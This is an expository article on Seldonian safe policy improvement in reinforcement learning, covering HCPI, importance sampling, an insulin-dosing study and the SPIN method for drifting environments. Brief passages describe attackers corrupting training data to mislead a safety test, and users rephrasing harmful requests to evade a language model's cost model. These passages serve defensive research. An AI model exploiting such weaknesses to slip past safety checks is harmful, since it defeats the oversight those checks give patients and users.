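# Safe policy improvement with Seldonian guarantees in changing environments and other hard reinforcement learning settings

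## Safe policy improvement when the environment does not change

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the results of past ones. An organisation already uses a decision rule, such as a doctor's dosing instructions or a website's rule for choosing advertisements, and wants a better one. Ordinary algorithms propose the rule that looks best on the recorded data, but with little data that rule can easily be worse than the old one. A safe algorithm proposes a new rule only if the data show, with a confidence the user chooses, that it meets a stated requirement. Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts and colleagues call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The early methods assume that the environment will respond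 to decisions in the future as it did in the past.

### An insulin prescription as a decision problem

A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before meals. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years. Too much causes hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), took a simple dosing formula as their example:

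dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the amount by which one unit lowers blood sugar. A physician has to set both numbers for each patient, and the first guess may be inaccurate. If blood sugar is on target, the dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate is 6 units with a CR of 10 and about 7 units with a CR of 8.5.

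Reinforcement learning treats this as a Markov decision process (MDP), with states (the patient's bodily condition), actions (doses), rewards, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The MDP is stationary if the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An episode is one run of decisions, here a day. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return. In the insulin study, each minute's reward was a penalty for the squared distance from 108 mg/dL, twice as heavy below that level as above it, and the return was the average reward over the day.

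The physician's current instructions are the baseline policy. Nobody wants to test a doubtful replacement on the patient, so the algorithm has to estimate the replacement's performance from days when the patient followed the baseline, which is called off-policy evaluation.

### The Seldonian requirement

Write D for the recorded data and alg(D) for the policy that the algorithm returns. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a failure probability α. The algorithm is Seldonian if

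Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α.

For plain policy improvement, g(π) is the baseline's performance minus the performance of π. It can also measure other quantities, such as the increase in low blood sugar in the insulin study, where the algorithm still maximized the overall return.

The probability is over the random draw of the data, since a given policy either meets the requirement or does not. If we collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a fraction α of the runs would return an unacceptable policy. When the evidence is too weak, as it may be with an unlucky data set, the algorithm keeps the baseline or reports "No Solution Found", and either outcome counts as acceptable.

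An algorithm that never returns a policy is Seldonian, so evaluating an algorithm also requires knowing how much data it needs before it starts to return policies. The parameter α limits the probability of returning a worse policy across all data sets, not the share of worse policies among those returned. An algorithm that returns no policy on 90% of data sets, a better policy on 5% and a worse one on 5% satisfies the requirement at α = 0.05, although half of the policies it returns are worse.

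### Searching on one part of the data, testing on another

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave an algorithm, HCPI, whose layout most later Seldonian methods follow.

1. Split the episodes into a search set and a test set. HCPI puts one fifth in the first and four fifths in the second.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy. HCPI looks for the policy with the highest predicted performance among those it expects to pass the coming test.
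3. From the test set, compute a lower bound L that exceeds the candidate's true performance with probability at most α.
4. Return the candidate if L reaches the required level. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

The split matters because searching over many policies on the same data favours those that pass by chance. If an algorithm checks two policies, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly can reach 10%. With 100 unacceptable policies and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The test set plays no part in choosing the candidate, so the algorithm runs a single test on it and the error rate stays at α. With a short list of candidates, an algorithm can instead divide α among them and test them all on the same data, as the insulin study did with 27 candidates.

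The search can still overfit, which leads to more refusals but does not affect the guarantee. To limit overfitting, HCPI mixes each candidate with the baseline, so the new policy can move only part of the way from the baseline to the candidate. It chooses the mixing share by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the search set.

Step 4 of HCPI doesn't account for error in the required performance level. The user supplies this level, and in the experiments it was an estimate of the baseline's performance. The insulin algorithm accounted for the error by also computing an upper bound on the baseline's performance and requiring the candidate's lower bound to exceed it.

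The guarantee also covers one update at a time. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of at least one bad policy over k updates by 2α. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kα. At α = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at twenty updates, so it provides no guarantee for sequences of that length or longer.

### Importance sampling

Step 3 needs an estimate of the candidate's performance from episodes that another policy produced. Let τ be an episode with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, up to step T. Its probability under a policy π is the probability of the first state, times π(aₜ | sₜ) for every step, times the transition and reward probabilities. Only the π factors depend on the policy. If one divides the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, everything about the environment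 cancels, and what remains is the importance weight:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate from one episode is w(τ) R(τ), where R(τ) is the recorded return. Its average under the old policy is

Σ_τ Pr(τ | old) · [Pr(τ | new) / Pr(τ | old)] · R(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | new) · R(τ) = ρ(new).

So the estimate is unbiased, and it needs no model of the patient's metabolism.

The cancellation fails for episodes that the old policy could never produce. If the new policy sometimes gives a dose that the old one never gave, episodes with that dose are missing from the sum. When returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in HCPI, the estimate is then too low, which errs on the side of caution. With negative returns it would be too high. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore assume that the old policies gave every action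 at least a fixed positive probability in every state. For the insulin patient, this means that the settings must have varied from day to day, because a record with a single pair of CR and CF contains no information about any other pair.

Importance sampling increases variance. Suppose the old policy chose a certain dose 20% of the time and the new one chooses it 80% of the time, so the weight for that step is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. These weights multiply across steps, so over ten such steps the total weight can reach 4^10, about a million.

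Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows how much this weakens a guarantee. If n independent values lie in a range of width b, then with probability at least 1 − α the true mean is no lower than the sample mean minus b·√(ln(1/α) / (2n)). With returns between 0 and 1, 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the square root is about 0.0387. For one decision, b is 4 and the margin is about 0.155, which is usable. For ten decisions, the margin is about 40,600, which is far too large to be useful because the true mean cannot exceed 1.

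The million-fold weight occurs only when the old policy makes its 20% choice ten times in a row, which happens about once in ten million episodes. A sample of 1,000 episodes will usually miss it, and the sample average will usually be below the true value.

### Exact and approximate bounds

HCPI offers three replacements for Hoeffding's inequality, and only one of them is exact. This is a concentration inequality that clips every weighted return at a level c. Clipping can only lower an average of non-negative numbers, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. Write m for the mean of the clipped values and s for their standard deviation. The bound is

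L = m − s·√(2 ln(2/α) / n) − 7c·ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

The bound now depends on c instead of the largest possible weight. HCPI uses a twentieth of the values to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's but may still be too loose. In the ten-step example, suppose that at each step the old policy chooses between two doses with probabilities of 20% and 80%, the new policy reverses those probabilities, and every return is 1. With c = 1 and 1,000 episodes, L is about 0.015 even though the new policy's true performance is 1, so a candidate that far from the baseline will not pass, however good it is.

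The second option is Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values, with replacement, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their means, with corrections for bias and skew. Both give tighter bounds than the concentration inequality, but their error rates can exceed α. Thomas and colleagues called an algorithm that uses them "semi-safe"; the later term is quasi-Seldonian.

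To compare the three, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution resembling that of weighted returns and computed lower bounds with a permitted error rate of 5%, repeating this 100,000 times. The bound from the concentration inequality was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the concentration inequality produced an improvement from 900 episodes, or 400 with the cross-validated search. The bootstrap produced one from as few as 50.

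The method was tested in repeated use on Mountain Car, a small grid world and an advertising problem built on company data. The allowed violation rate was 5%, and the observed rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two. These runs reused old test data in later searches, which strictly speaking breaks the separation in step 1. The resulting error was expected to be small compared with how conservative the exact bound is, and the low violation rates are consistent with this.

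SPIBB uses an estimated model of the environment instead of importance sampling, and keeps to the baseline policy wherever data are scarce. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) places both SPIBB and HCPI within Seldonian reinforcement learning.

### The insulin results

The insulin algorithm avoided the long product of weights by drawing one pair of CR and CF at random from the physician's range each day and using it all day. A candidate was a smaller range, a quarter the size of the original, so the ratio of probabilities was 4 for a pair inside the smaller range and 0 for a pair outside it, regardless of how many doses the day contained. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it used t-tests, with α = 0.05.

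Thomas and colleagues ran the quasi-Seldonian algorithm 200 times on one simulated adult, in a metabolic simulator that US regulators accept in place of some animal trials. It never chose settings that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an acceptable change with one month of data, and always did with five. A similar algorithm without the constraint always proposed a change, but needed about 75 days of data before its proposals increased low blood sugar in fewer than 5% of runs. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies often at roughly the same point, so its test added little delay.

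The experiment also shows that the guarantee applies only to what the constraint specifies. The new settings often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was correct because each of the 27 candidates either broke the new constraint or lowered the return.

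### Corrupted data

All these bounds assume the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how far an attacker could mislead the safety test by altering the training data, and found some existing methods extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points. This is unsurprising because the weights can be so large. In the ten-step example, one false episode with the largest weight and a return of 1 would add more than 1,000 to a plain average over 1,000 episodes. Ordinary recording errors can do the same damage, so this sensitivity matters for any hospital database. Ozisik and Thomas also proposed a more robust algorithm and demonstrated it on a grid world and a diabetes simulation. NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020) suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace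 medical oversight.

### The same template for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian template to it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They fitted one model to judgments of helpfulness and another, the cost model, to judgments of harm. The algorithm searches for a language model that maximizes predicted helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on predicted harm, and returns the language model only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate can answer those prompts itself.

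In 30 trials with a small model and α = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to put the true failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the method would refuse an unsafe one. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five cost limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a held-out test, missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 fresh prompts and judged the new method's more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. "Safe" here means that the average score from the cost model stays under a limit. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the cost model's scores, and a model can meet the limit while still giving a few very harmful answers.

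It also assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. HCPI has the same weakness, so its guarantee is only approximate if the environment drifts, even with the exact bound. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. Retraining keeps the policy recent but does not restore the guarantee, since the test still treats old returns as a fair sample of future ones. SPIN, an algorithm by Chandak and colleagues, instead forecasts how each policy will perform in a later episode.

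## Forecasting a policy's performance when the environment drifts

An insulin prescription that suits a patient in January may be wrong by June, because weight, diet and sensitivity to insulin change. HCPI would average returns from January through June, even though the patient will use the new prescription only from July. Chandak and colleagues instead applied the safety requirement to the period when the new policy will run.

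### A requirement about a future episode

SPIN treats the environment as a sequence of MDPs, one for each episode. Transition probabilities and rewards can differ between episodes, while the states, actions, discount factor and starting conditions stay the same. The change must be passive, meaning it comes from outside causes and the agent's past actions do not affect it.

Write ρ(π, i) for the performance of policy π in episode i. After k episodes, the user wants a policy for episode k + δ, where δ is the number of episodes ahead. With π_b as the baseline policy, the algorithm must satisfy

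Pr( ρ(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ ρ(π_b, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α.

When the environment drifts, the algorithm has to forecast the performance of both the baseline and the new policy. A long record of the baseline would show how well it will do next if the environment were stationary, but under drift, a prescription that worked for years may be getting worse. The algorithm may be right to choose a new policy that will perform worse than the baseline does today, if the baseline's performance is about to fall even lower.

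No useful algorithm can meet this requirement if the environment may change arbitrarily. Two environments could behave identically for k episodes but differ in episode k + δ, when the candidate beats the baseline in the first environment and loses to it in the second. The data from the first k episodes have the same distribution in both environments, so the algorithm switches to the candidate with the same probability in each. The guarantee limits this probability to at most α in the second environment, so it is also at most α in the first, however good the candidate looks.

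A conference reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper asked whether adding a state to the MDP would solve the problem. Including the episode number in the state makes the process formally stationary, but the recorded data then include no states with future episode numbers, which are the ones that matter.

### Small drift can still mean large changes in performance

Earlier work on drifting MDPs usually limits how far the environment can move between consecutive episodes. Suppose that, for every state and action, the transition probabilities change by at most εP (adding up the absolute changes over all next states) and the expected reward by at most εR. Rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax. Chandak and colleagues proved that the performance of any policy then changes by at most L per episode, where

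L = γ·Rmax·εP / (1 − γ)² + εR / (1 − γ).

This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on the rate of change. A shift in rewards adds up over the steps of an episode, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). A shift in transitions also changes which states the agent reaches later, so the factor appears a second time.

With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1, εP = 0.001 and εR = 0, L is 9.9. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so a 0.1 percentage point change in the transitions allows performance to move by about 5% of its range in one episode. After 20 episodes the bound is 198, almost the whole range.

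The paper gives an example with γ = 0 in which the bound holds with equality. The first term vanishes when γ = 0, and the expected reward and the performance both fall by 0.2, so the example does not test the term that produced the 9.9.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, later derived the largest possible difference between a policy's values in two similar MDPs. In their worst case, the agent stays in a good state forever in one MDP, but in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a bad state that it never leaves. Rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives 9.43 for the numbers above, so the 9.9 is close to the largest possible difference for one episode. For the drift accumulated over 20 episodes, the formula gives about 99.5 instead of 198. A margin of 99.5 is still half the range, and a safety test that used it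 would almost never accept a candidate.

### A smooth performance trend

Chandak and colleagues therefore made an assumption about performance itself. For every policy π and every episode i from 1 to k + δ,

ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)·w + ξᵢ.

Mᵢ is the MDP of episode i, and φ(i) is a basis, which is a list of fixed functions of the episode number. The weights w are unknown and can differ between policies. The noise terms ξᵢ are independent with mean zero, and their spread can vary between episodes. If φ contains only the constant 1, the trend is flat and the method reduces to a stationary one. If it contains 1 and i, the trend is a straight line.

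The performance trend is φ(i)·w, and the guarantee compares the trends of two policies in episode k + δ. It does not cover the noise in that episode, so the policy with the better trend can still perform worse then.

The user has to choose φ beforehand. Chandak and colleagues suggest goodness-of-fit tests to check the choice, but these can check the fit only on past data, while the assumption requires the same weights to hold in the future episode too. The assumption also excludes sudden breaks, such as damage to a robot, and noise that carries over between episodes, such as an infection that disturbs a patient's blood sugar for several days.

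Chandak and colleagues leave open the question of what the assumption means for the environment. If only the rewards drift, performance is a weighted sum of expected rewards with fixed weights, so if those rewards are linear combinations of the functions in φ, performance is too. Transition probabilities, however, multiply across steps. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 only if two steps in a row succeed, and both steps have the same chance of success, which follows a cosine wave across episodes. Performance is then the square of that chance, which contains a second wave of twice the frequency. With long episodes, φ may need many more functions than it would take to describe the drift in the environment.

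The paper proposes a Fourier basis for φ, which builds the trend from sine and cosine waves. As printed, the basis consists of a constant and the functions sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx) for n = 1 to d, all divided by √(d + 1). If x is the episode number i, which is a whole number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1. The basis can then represent only a flat trend, and the regression has no unique solution. The user therefore has to rescale time. For example, with one episode a day and x = i/365, the slowest wave repeats once a year.

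The trend then repeats every year. Because φ has a fixed number of functions while the number of episodes can grow without limit, the trend must have some lasting pattern, such as a cycle. A patient whose sensitivity to insulin declines steadily for ten years does not fit a yearly cycle. The choice of time scale also affects the forecast. If the user divides time by k + δ, the future episode falls at x = 1, where all the printed functions have the same values as at x = 0. The forecast would then always equal the fitted value at the start of the record. Waves of half the frequency, such as cos(πnx), avoid this problem.

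### From averages to forecasts

In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) treated off-policy evaluation as a forecasting problem. They pointed out that an average over past episodes lags behind a trend. If a policy is steadily getting worse, the average overestimates its current performance, even as more data arrive. They computed one importance-sampling estimate per episode and predicted the next value with ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models.

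They tested this on a version of Mountain Car where wear gradually weakened the car's acceleration, so that returns fell from about −400 to −650. The root-mean-square error was 17.2 for the forecasts and 68.2 for the average. On data from one large company's website, where purchases per visit drifted strongly, forecasting halved the error. They gave no theoretical results for the method, which evaluated a given policy without searching for a better one.

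Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) added a policy search in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, fits a regression to a policy's estimated past performances to forecast its future performance, and adjusts the policy to raise that forecast.

Forecasting and averaging can lead to different decisions about the same candidate policy. Suppose a candidate's estimates for episodes 1 to 4 are 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 2, which is better than a baseline steady at 1.5. But the best-fitting straight line falls by 0.6 per episode, from 2.9 to 1.1, and reaches 0.5 in episode 5, which is worse than the baseline. With only four episodes, a stationary t-test would be too uncertain to accept the candidate. If the same decline took 40 episodes, with ten at 3, twenty at 2 and ten at 1, the test's margin would shrink to about 0.2 and the candidate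 would pass, even though the straight-line forecast for the next episode would be about 0.85.

A regression forecast is a weighted sum of past estimates. In the four-episode example,

0.5 = (−0.5 × 3) + (0 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) + (1 × 1).

The first episode has a negative weight, so a policy that did worse in that episode would get a higher forecast. This is how the regression accounts for a rising trend. Methods that weight all episodes equally, or favour recent ones, use no negative weights, so they cannot extrapolate a rise.

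The weights add up to 1, so the forecast is still correct on average if the environment is stationary. But if the four estimates are independent and equally noisy, the variance of the forecast is six times that of their average.

In simulations with drift, Prognosticator generally came closer to the best possible performance than two methods that adapt to past or recent data. The exception was insulin dosing, where the version that uses ordinary regression, as SPIN does, gained little because the importance-sampling estimates were too noisy. A second version, which gives more weight to episodes the new policy would have been likely to produce, did well there too, but its forecasts can be biased.

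*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* has since criticised both steps of Prognosticator, the estimation of past performance and the extrapolation.

SPIN uses the same two steps, so the limitations described in this 2025 paper apply to it too. Prognosticator also has no safety test, because it produces a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty.

### Measuring the uncertainty of a forecast

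Like Prognosticator, SPIN starts with one importance-weighted estimate per past episode. It weights each reward by the importance ratios of only the actions taken up to that step. It then fits a trend to the estimates by least squares and uses it to forecast performance in episode k + δ. If the new policy will run for several episodes, SPIN averages the forecasts for all of them.

The uncertainty is hard to measure because history happens only once. Each episode has its own MDP and usually supplies a single estimate. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, a method from econometrics that creates alternative histories from the errors of the regression:

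1. Fit the trend and record the error in each episode. In the example, the fitted values are 2.9, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.1, and the errors are 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1.
2. Flip the sign of each error with probability one half, and add the results to the fitted values.
3. Fit the trend to this new series and compute its forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Four episodes allow 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns, and their forecasts range from 0.2 to 0.8. All of them are below the baseline's 1.5.

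The percentile method takes its bounds directly from this spread. The t-statistic method also estimates a standard error for each series and divides the forecast's deviation by it. Write ρ̂ for the original forecast, ŝ for its estimated standard error, and ρ̂\* and ŝ\* for the same quantities in a new series. Then

t\* = (ρ̂\* − ρ̂) / ŝ\*,

and the interval runs from ρ̂ − ŝ·t\*(1 − α/2) to ρ̂ − ŝ·t\*(α/2), where t\*(q) is the value below which a share q of the t\* values lie.

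In the example, ŝ is about 0.187 and the most extreme values of t\* are about ±2.0, so the full range becomes 0.125 to 0.875. This is wider than the percentile range because fitting a line to the data leaves errors that are smaller than the true noise, and the t-statistic corrects for some of this. SPIN uses the t-statistic in the safety test, where accuracy matters most, and the percentile method during the search because it needs less computation.

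Other common methods for computing confidence intervals do not suit this problem. The pairs bootstrap resamples pairs of times and estimates, but episode numbers are a fixed sequence, not a random sample. The residual bootstrap resamples errors across episodes, which assumes that all episodes are equally noisy. Their noise differs because different past policies produce very different importance weights. The block bootstrap resamples blocks of consecutive episodes and assumes a stationary process, but here the environment drifts. Student's t-distribution requires normal errors with equal variance, whereas importance-weighted returns are often skewed, with rare extreme values.

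The wild bootstrap keeps each error in its own episode and randomly flips its sign. This preserves differences in noise between episodes but removes any skew, because each error becomes equally likely to be positive or negative. The interval can therefore be wrong when there are few episodes and the weights are highly skewed.

### Choosing and testing a candidate

SPIN searches for the policy with the highest lower bound on its future performance, because a policy with a high but very uncertain forecast would probably fail the safety test. The search follows the gradient of the lower bound, computed by differentiating through the regression and the bootstrap. It also rewards policies for keeping some randomness in their actions, because later importance sampling will use the data they collect.

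As in the insulin study, the candidate passes the safety test only if its lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound, but here the bounds are on forecasts. Each bound has an error probability of α/2, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most α, even if the two errors are related. The printed pseudocode is stricter because it halves α twice, once before computing each interval and again inside the calculation.

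In the example, the candidate's lower bound is far below the baseline's 1.5, so SPIN keeps the baseline. It then collects more episodes, divides them between the search and test sets, and tries again. SPIN reuses old test episodes, as repeated runs of HCPI do, which narrows the intervals but adds some error.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

The theorem behind SPIN concerns the interval for one policy π. It assumes that performance follows the smooth trend, that the past policies gave every action at least a fixed positive probability in every state, that the recorded episodes are independent, and that φ is a Fourier basis. Then, as k → ∞,

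Pr( ρ̂ − ŝ·t\*(1 − α/2) ≤ ρ(π, k + δ) ≤ ρ̂ − ŝ·t\*(α/2) ) → 1 − α.

The proof adapts a result about regression weights, using the fact that a forecast is a linear combination of those weights. It requires a regression with a unique solution, so it applies only after the user has rescaled time. It does not cover the straight line in the example.

The independence condition is hard to maintain when SPIN is used repeatedly. Once SPIN has used earlier episodes to choose a policy, later episodes depend on the earlier ones through that choice.

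The theorem's main limitation is that it guarantees coverage only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. It doesn't establish how many episodes are enough, or how far the coverage can fall below 1 − α with 50 or 500 of them. The condition on past policies keeps the importance weights finite, but it still allows the million-fold weights of the ten-step example. With weights that large, coverage might get close to 1 − α only after far more episodes than any realistic record contains. HCPI's concentration inequality holds for any number of episodes in a stationary environment, but SPIN has no such bound for a drifting one, so it is quasi-Seldonian even when all its assumptions hold.

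## How well the forecasts hold, and changes the agent causes

Only experiments can show how often SPIN fails on a realistic record. Chandak and colleagues ran it in two simulations with α = 0.05.

### A recommender and a simulated patient

The recommender suggests products to a user whose interest in each product follows a seasonal cycle. Its baseline policy suggests products in proportion to their rewards at the start. The diabetes simulation uses the same dosing formula as the 2019 insulin study, but the patient's insulin sensitivity and other bodily parameters swing between two known configurations. The baseline is a pair of CR and CF values close to the best for the first day.

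The researchers ran each simulation at four speeds of change, with speed 0 meaning no change. For comparison, they ran a safe method that assumes a stationary environment. This method, modelled on HCPI, tests a candidate policy on its average performance over past episodes.

They tried 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters (settings the user chooses, such as the size of the Fourier basis) for each algorithm, speed and simulation. They averaged the results over all combinations, because a user cannot know the best one in advance. They ran each combination ten times on the recommender and once on the slower diabetes simulation. Because the size of the basis varied, SPIN often used a basis that did not match the true trend.

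The table gives the recommender results. Both safe methods split their data evenly between the search and test sets, and the improvements are normalised gains over the baseline.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Violation rate, stationary safe method | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Violation rate, forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
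| Improvement, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement, stationary safe method | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement, forecasts without a safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At speeds 2 and 3, SPIN deployed policies worse than the baseline more often than its 5% target allows. Each rate comes from 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error is at most about 0.25 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the excess. The rates count a run as safe if SPIN kept the baseline, so the share of worse policies among the new ones it deployed must have been higher.

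When nothing changed, the stationary method gained more than SPIN, since an average is less noisy than a forecast. Under drift, SPIN gained more than twice as much.

The stationary method failed most often when the drift was slowest. Fast drift scatters the estimates of past performance, which widens the confidence intervals, so the method rarely leaves the baseline. Slow drift leaves the intervals narrow. Suppose a candidate's past average beats the baseline's by 0.5, but the advantage will be gone by the next episode. The candidate passes if the margin of error is 0.3, as it might be with slow drift, whereas fast drift might raise the margin to 0.7, and the method would then keep the baseline only because the data are noisy. Chandak and colleagues conclude that assuming stationarity can be harmful even when change is slow.

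On the diabetes simulation, the two methods improved performance by about the same amount, but only SPIN kept its violation rate near 5%. The stationary method sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but it also deployed bad ones, which cancelled the gain. These violation rates are less precise than those for the recommender, because the researchers could not compute a policy's exact performance in the diabetes simulator. Instead, for each episode, they compared the average return of all newly deployed policies with the baseline's average return, so good policies could offset a bad one in the average.

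### The reviewers' questions

One conference reviewer objected that the paper by Chandak and colleagues had no ablation, a study that removes or changes one component at a time, so nobody could tell which parts of SPIN mattered. The published paper has one for the recommender, and it indicates that the test on held-out data provides nearly all of the safety. Removing this test raised the violation rate to around 40% under drift and barely improved performance. Having SPIN search for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound made little difference, with violation rates of 4.9%, 6.3% and 7.1% at speeds 1 to 3.

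A smaller test set, with a quarter of the data, lowered the violation rates to 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%. It also lowered the improvement, because it made the test harder for candidates to pass.

The reviewer also asked how much the wild bootstrap contributed. The ablation does not show this, because no version of SPIN used a different kind of interval.

Other reviewers asked whether the user has to know the basis in advance, how many real problems have smooth trends, and how much data SPIN needs before it is safe. The runs with mismatched bases suggest that a rough basis can be good enough, as does the diabetes simulation, where nonlinear equations turn the swing in bodily parameters into a trend of unknown shape. But both simulations change in regular cycles, which suits a Fourier basis. Neither the experiments nor the theorem establishes how many episodes are enough.

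### Where the guarantee breaks down

Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN may not be safe when performance jumps. The data from before the jump may contain no sign of it. In that case, a policy that has performed steadily for 500 episodes gets a narrow interval around the wrong forecast.

Noise that carries over between episodes also makes the intervals too narrow, because the wild bootstrap treats seven bad days in a row as seven independent observations. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, which halves with each further day. Over a long record, the variance of an average is three times what it would be with independent noise. At α = 0.05, a bound on a flat trend would then fail about 13% of the time instead of 2.5%.

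Importance sampling requires the probability with which the old policy chose each action. Software can record these probabilities, but for a doctor's decisions someone has to estimate them, which can bias the forecast. Suppose the old policy chose a dose 25% of the time, the estimate is 20%, and the new policy chooses it 80% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 4 instead of 3.2. After ten such choices the weight, which is the product of these ratios, is about nine times its correct value. Collecting more episodes does not correct this error if the estimate stays the same.

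SPIN's reuse of test data seems to matter less. SPIN had no violations on the recommender without drift, even though it reused its data. Chandak and colleagues argue that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming stationarity. Under drift, however, their experiments cannot separate the effect of reuse from the other reasons SPIN missed its target.

SPIN's guarantee, like HCPI's, covers one update at a time. If a clinic updates a prescription 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one worse policy is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5% over all 20 updates, the clinic could set α = 0.0025 for each. With normally distributed errors, this makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide, so fewer candidates pass. The clinic would also need more than the 500 bootstrap samples that SPIN drew in its safety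 tests, because each bound would depend on the most extreme 0.125% of the resampled values, and 0.125% of 500 is less than one value.

### Calendar patterns and bounds on bad outcomes

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* replaces the fitted trend with recurring calendar features, such as the weekday or season. To forecast a policy's performance next Monday, its estimator, OPFV, uses records from past Mondays and multiplies each action's importance weight by seven. A regression model then corrects for differences between next Monday and past ones, and any remaining bias comes from errors in that correction.

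OPFV does not require smooth change, so it can handle a sudden holiday rush if the record contains an earlier one. But it covers only single decisions, not sequences such as a day of insulin doses. Finer calendar features also leave fewer records to average. In simulations, OPFV was more accurate than Prognosticator and two stationary estimators, except when the calendar had little influence on rewards and all four did about equally well.

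The researchers also used OPFV to learn policies from one month of logs from Kuaishou, a video app. The estimated average watch ratio (time watched divided by video length) in the following month was 1.67 for OPFV, 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for the best stationary method. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs and the standard deviations ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. OPFV also has no safety test.

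A prescription that works well on average can still cause a few dangerous days. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) therefore bounds the whole distribution of returns, which also gives bounds on the median, the variance and the average of the worst 5% of episodes. When the environment drifts smoothly, the paper forecasts the probability that the return stays below each of several thresholds, with approximate intervals from the wild bootstrap. In a simulated recommender, these intervals were more reliable than ones that ignored the drift, though they widened as change got faster. For a sudden change, the paper gives an exact bound, but the user must supply a limit ε on how far any of these probabilities can shift. With returns between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the mean falls by at most 0.1, but the bound on the worst 5% becomes useless because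 the shift could move 10% of episodes to the lowest possible return.

### A robot that wears out its motors

All these methods assume passive change, meaning change that the agent's actions don't cause. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts sudden shifts in what an agent observes, makes the same assumption. But a medical treatment can change the patient, and recommendations can change what users like.

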